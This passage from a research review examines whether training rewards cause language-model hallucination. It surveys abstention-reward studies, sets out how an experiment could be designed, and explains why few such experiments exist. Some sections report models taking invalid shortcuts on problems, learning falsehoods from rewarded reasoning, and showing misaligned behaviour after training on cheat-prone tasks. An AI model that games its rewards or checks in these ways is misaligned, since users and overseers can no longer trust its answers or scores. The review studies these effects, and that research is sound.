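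Testing whether the penalty has a larger effect on one group of facts than on another takes about twice as many questions per group as measuring the effect in one group alone, because both estimates contain noise. If the experiment has three planned comparisons, the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons requires about a third more questions and runs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) provides a single statistical model for comparing more than two language models on the same questions, but an experimenter would have to extend it to include the variation between training runs.

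### Would the results apply to real facts and larger models?

*How do language models learn facts?* argues that relatively small models trained on invented biographies store and use facts in much the same way as large models. This supports using small models to study knowledge, but it doesn't show that small and large models decide when to abstain in the same way. A larger model may have better self-knowledge or a stronger tendency to answer.

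Repeating the experiment at several sizes within one model family would help. Yin's training increased correct refusals by 52.5 percentage points in a model with 7 billion parameters, 75.0 points in one with 14 billion and 73.8 points in one with 32 billion, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a trend. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* mainly used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and checked its main findings on models of up to 32 billion, but left models of 70 billion or more to future work.

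Invented facts are also simpler than real ones. The articles never contradict one another, and a person's name gives no clue to the answer. In real text, a model can often make a partly informed guess, such as about someone's nationality. The experimenter could imitate this by assigning the same university to 60% of the people born in each invented city. If the model knew only a person's birthplace, guessing that university would be worthwhile under a penalty of 1, which requires a 50% chance of being right, but not under a penalty of 3, which requires 75%.

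A direct test on real facts is still necessary. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model on TriviaQA questions to decide which of the original model's answers to show. On new TriviaQA questions, the copy showed more answers than a filter based on the original model's confidence (30.9% against 20.2%), and fewer of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). On Natural Questions, the copy also beat the filter on average but scored slightly below 0, so abstaining on every question would have scored better. A decision rule can transfer poorly even between two sets of real questions, so good results on invented people don't guarantee good results on real ones.

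The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to larger models than its size. If the penalty removes guesses about withheld facts, leaves answers about taught facts unchanged, and has a similar effect on real questions at several model sizes, it is reasonable to expect the same mechanism in larger models. The percentage of errors removed would not carry over, because it depends on how many facts the experimenter chose to withhold. Experimenters should therefore report results separately for each group of facts, without a combined hallucination rate.

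## Why few such experiments have been run

Many researchers have retrained models with different rewards for abstaining, and several have controlled or measured what a model knows. Experiments that do both to find the cause of hallucinations are much rarer. The table compares some of the closest studies.

| Study | Changed the reward? | How it dealt with knowledge | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Yes | Sampled 256 answers to each training question | Reduce hallucinations |
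| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Measured forced-answer accuracy before and after training | Reduce hallucinations without losing skills |
| He and colleagues | Yes | Measured forced-answer accuracy after training | Make models follow a stated confidence target |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Checked whether any sampled answer was correct | Balance accuracy and abstention |
| Simhi and colleagues | No, only the prompt | Collected six answers to each question beforehand | Classify errors by knowledge and certainty |
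| *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* | No | Varied the share of new facts in fine-tuning | Test whether new facts cause hallucinations |
| Naboulsi | No | Compared obscure works with invented ones | Separate incentive from capability |

None of these studies randomly assigned both the facts a model learned and the reward it received. Yu and colleagues list even the simpler test, which varies only the reward, as missing. Their survey includes developers' reports up to 30 August 2026, but they describe it as not exhaustive, so they could have overlooked a study. A developer could also have run one without publishing it.

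### A near match

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* comes close to combining the two interventions. Two researchers at Cornell University continued the pretraining of six open base models on articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. They then fine-tuned the models and trained them with GRPO on questions about these texts. In a second set of runs, they trained already post-trained versions of the models on TriviaQA.

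The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so a model could earn it with reasoning that contained a false statement, such as that Mount Everest is in Arizona. After training, the models' recall of false statements from rewarded answers had risen by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about held-out questions. The researchers measured recall with multiple-choice questions that offered the false statement and three alternatives, so these figures don't show how often a model would repeat the falsehood unprompted. Rewarding a false statement also made the model about 7% less likely to abstain from it later.

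This comparison doesn't test one reward rule against another, because the researchers did no training on the held-out questions. They could have combined the two interventions by leaving a random subset of the texts out of pretraining and training some copies of the model with a penalty for wrong answers. They could then have compared how often each copy guessed about the missing texts.

### Access to models and rewards

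The best-documented obstacle is that outsiders can't inspect how developers trained their closed models. Naboulsi used open models for the main tests because closed ones have no available base version to compare them with. Mohamadi and colleagues note that developers of leading reasoning models have not documented their reward functions.

Outsiders can compare successive releases of a model, but the releases may differ in more than the rewards used in training. Ren and colleagues measured how often three families of commercial models took invalid shortcuts on the same scientific problems. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. New rewards, new training data or a different model size could explain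 these changes.

Public information about the training doesn't solve this problem if several parts of the training changed together. Yu and colleagues discuss a comparison of 12 pairs of models before and after reasoning training. Scores on two sets of factual questions rose in all four pairs that used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, while scores on TriviaQA fell in the three that used only reinforcement learning. The data, rewards and optimisers also differed between the pairs, so the comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused the decline.

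Developers publish some hallucination rates. Yu and colleagues note that results on PersonQA, for example, follow the protocol in the developer's system card (the safety and performance report published with a model), and they warn against combining such results into one ranking. A hallucination rate describes the finished model and does not show how training scored a wrong answer relative to an abstention. A penalty in a developer's evaluation, such as the Anthropic one that Horokh and Rizzo mention, also does not show that the developer used the same penalty in training.

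### The cost of retraining

Retraining takes much more computation than prompting. Training on 5,000 questions with eight answers each requires 40,000 sampled answers in a single pass, almost as many as the 43,200 in Naboulsi's main experiment. With 20 runs for each of two rewards, the total is 1.6 million, and training also requires updating the model's weights. Even reading a large model's activations can require more hardware than a researcher has. Naboulsi couldn't run his probe on the planned 70-billion-parameter model because his graphics card had only 12 GB of memory.

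Cost is a weaker explanation for the lack of experiments on small models. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* reports results for 12 combinations of model and dataset, each requiring its own reinforcement-learning run. Twelve runs could instead train six copies of one small model under each of two rewards. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, six runs per reward and 1,000 test questions would be enough to detect a difference of about 9 points. Several of the penalty experiments found much larger differences. The Cornell researchers were asking a different question, so it made sense for them to test more models rather than repeat runs on one.

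### What researchers were trying to improve

Most researchers who changed the reward were trying to build a better model, which doesn't require knowing why the original model guessed. Gao and colleagues used accuracy-only and three-way rewards as baselines for their own method. *To Answer or to Abstain* similarly presents fixed rewards for refusing as a conventional approach that fails. Jha and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining and concluded that doing so gives direct control over the trade-off between raising accuracy and reducing hallucinations.

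*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) shows how researchers can miss a useful causal test. The study trained a model to answer from supplied documents, with a reward based on a list of requirements for each answer. Reinforcement learning raised the model's benchmark score from 22.8 to 24.6, but it also made answers longer and increased failures on requirements to avoid hallucination by about 2%. The researchers suspected that the model was writing more to satisfy the requirements, so they tried other rewards.

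One of the new reward designs penalised long reasoning, and the benchmark score fell to 20.91. Another added a reward based on the overall pass rate, but the score was no better than before reinforcement learning. The researchers had noticed that the reward might affect hallucination and had trained models that could test this, but they judged the new rewards by other results. The table for this experiment gives benchmark scores and response lengths but no hallucination rates.

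Academic publishing probably encourages this choice, since a method with a higher score is easier to present as a contribution than an experiment that may find no difference. These papers don't prove this, though. The researchers may instead have cared more about fixing the problem than explaining it.

### Measuring knowledge and separating the causes

To explain a model's errors, an experimenter must first establish what the model knows. Kim and colleagues argue that whether a model has a piece of knowledge "cannot be verified from the outside", because a model that fails to give an answer may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it.

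An audit covered 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. About 15% concluded that the model needed external knowledge, but roughly three quarters of these had not checked whether different wording, instructions or sampling settings would remove the error. In a survey of 24 first authors, 19 ranked the availability of knowledge as the most important dimension of hallucination. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The survey is small, and the audit would have missed papers on abstention that didn't use "hallucination" in the title. Even so, the findings suggest that researchers often recognise these distinctions without building them into their experiments.

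Such experiments are rare partly because missing knowledge, invalid inference and pressure from the reward can all leave the same observable record, as Yu and colleagues note. This is a harder problem than measuring what a model knows, because experimenters can control its knowledge by teaching it invented facts and withholding others.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* adds another complication, since a reward can apparently teach a model false facts. The model may later repeat such a fact because it has learned it, even when guessing is no longer rewarded. Although the reward caused the error, stating a penalty in the prompt might not remove it. Penalizing wrong answers during training might not have prevented it either, because the false statement came from reasoning that led to a correct final answer.

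Researchers also disagree about which explanations to compare. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* considers whether a model lacks the relevant information or has it but follows the wrong line of inference. In its account, associations common in pretraining can override a condition stated in the prompt. Both explanations are capability causes, so deciding between them would not show what role incentives play.

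Studies that start from the incentive explanation often test predictions that other explanations share. *Wrong with Confidence* uses the incentive explanation to predict that a model will usually guess when a question omits necessary information, and that its wording won't reveal the guess. A model that learned to write confidently by imitating its training text would do the same. Questioning a finished model can therefore support the incentive explanation without showing that a reward caused the behaviour.

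### Tests left for later

In an appendix, Ren and colleagues conjecture, "without claiming causality", that shortcuts are a rational response to rewards based only on the final answer. Under such a reward, guessing an answer and checking it is always better than giving up, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether it was guessed or derived. They didn't test this with a controlled training ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the training, but they call one "the natural follow-up".

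All the researchers worked at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They may not have had access to Qwen's full training process or the budget to repeat it, but they could have tested the conjecture on a small open model. Their study was about how shortcuts distort benchmark scores, which they could show without identifying the cause. Naboulsi also describes an intervention on the reward as "the natural next study".

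*Why Language Models Hallucinate* made the original argument about incentives. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, but the paper reports no comparison of rewards. Developers could adopt its proposed grading rule without knowing how much hallucination past rewards had caused.

If penalizing errors reduces them, developers may see little practical need for an experiment on what caused them. They may also want to keep their training rewards secret from competitors. Both reasons are inferences, since none of these studies documents how a developer made this decision. Knowing the cause would still help developers when a penalty removes many correct answers along with the wrong ones, because they then have to decide whether to improve the model's knowledge, its self-knowledge or the reward.

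Researchers with access to a large model can train it to study the effects of a reward when they consider the question important enough. Naboulsi describes a 2026 study, on a topic other than citations, in which Qi and colleagues trained a frontier-scale model on 80 tasks they had identified as open to cheating, then found misaligned behaviour far outside those tasks.

### What outsiders can now do

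Open checkpoints and cheaper training have removed much of the difficulty for small models, but not for closed ones.

| Obstacle | Small open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing base models and checkpoints | Families such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 provide them | Only the developer can test or release them |
| Unknown rewards | Experimenters can choose their own | Only the developer can disclose them |
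| Cost of retraining | A few runs are affordable for a small team, but dozens may not be | Only the developer can repeat a training stage from the original checkpoint |
| Uncertain knowledge | Experimenters can teach some facts and withhold others | Outsiders can reword questions and require answers, but can't check the training text |

For small models, the main obstacle is probably that researchers haven't decided to run the experiment. A university group could start with one model, two rewards and a few hundred invented facts, then add runs if the first results were promising. The group would learn whether a reward can produce guessing in that model, but not whether the same reward produced the guessing in a commercial assistant.

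A developer could help answer the second question without releasing any weights. It could ask its stored checkpoints the same factual questions and publish their coverage and forced-answer accuracy, along with how each training stage scored correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. To isolate the effect of the reward, it would also need to rerun one stage from the same checkpoint, changing only the reward.
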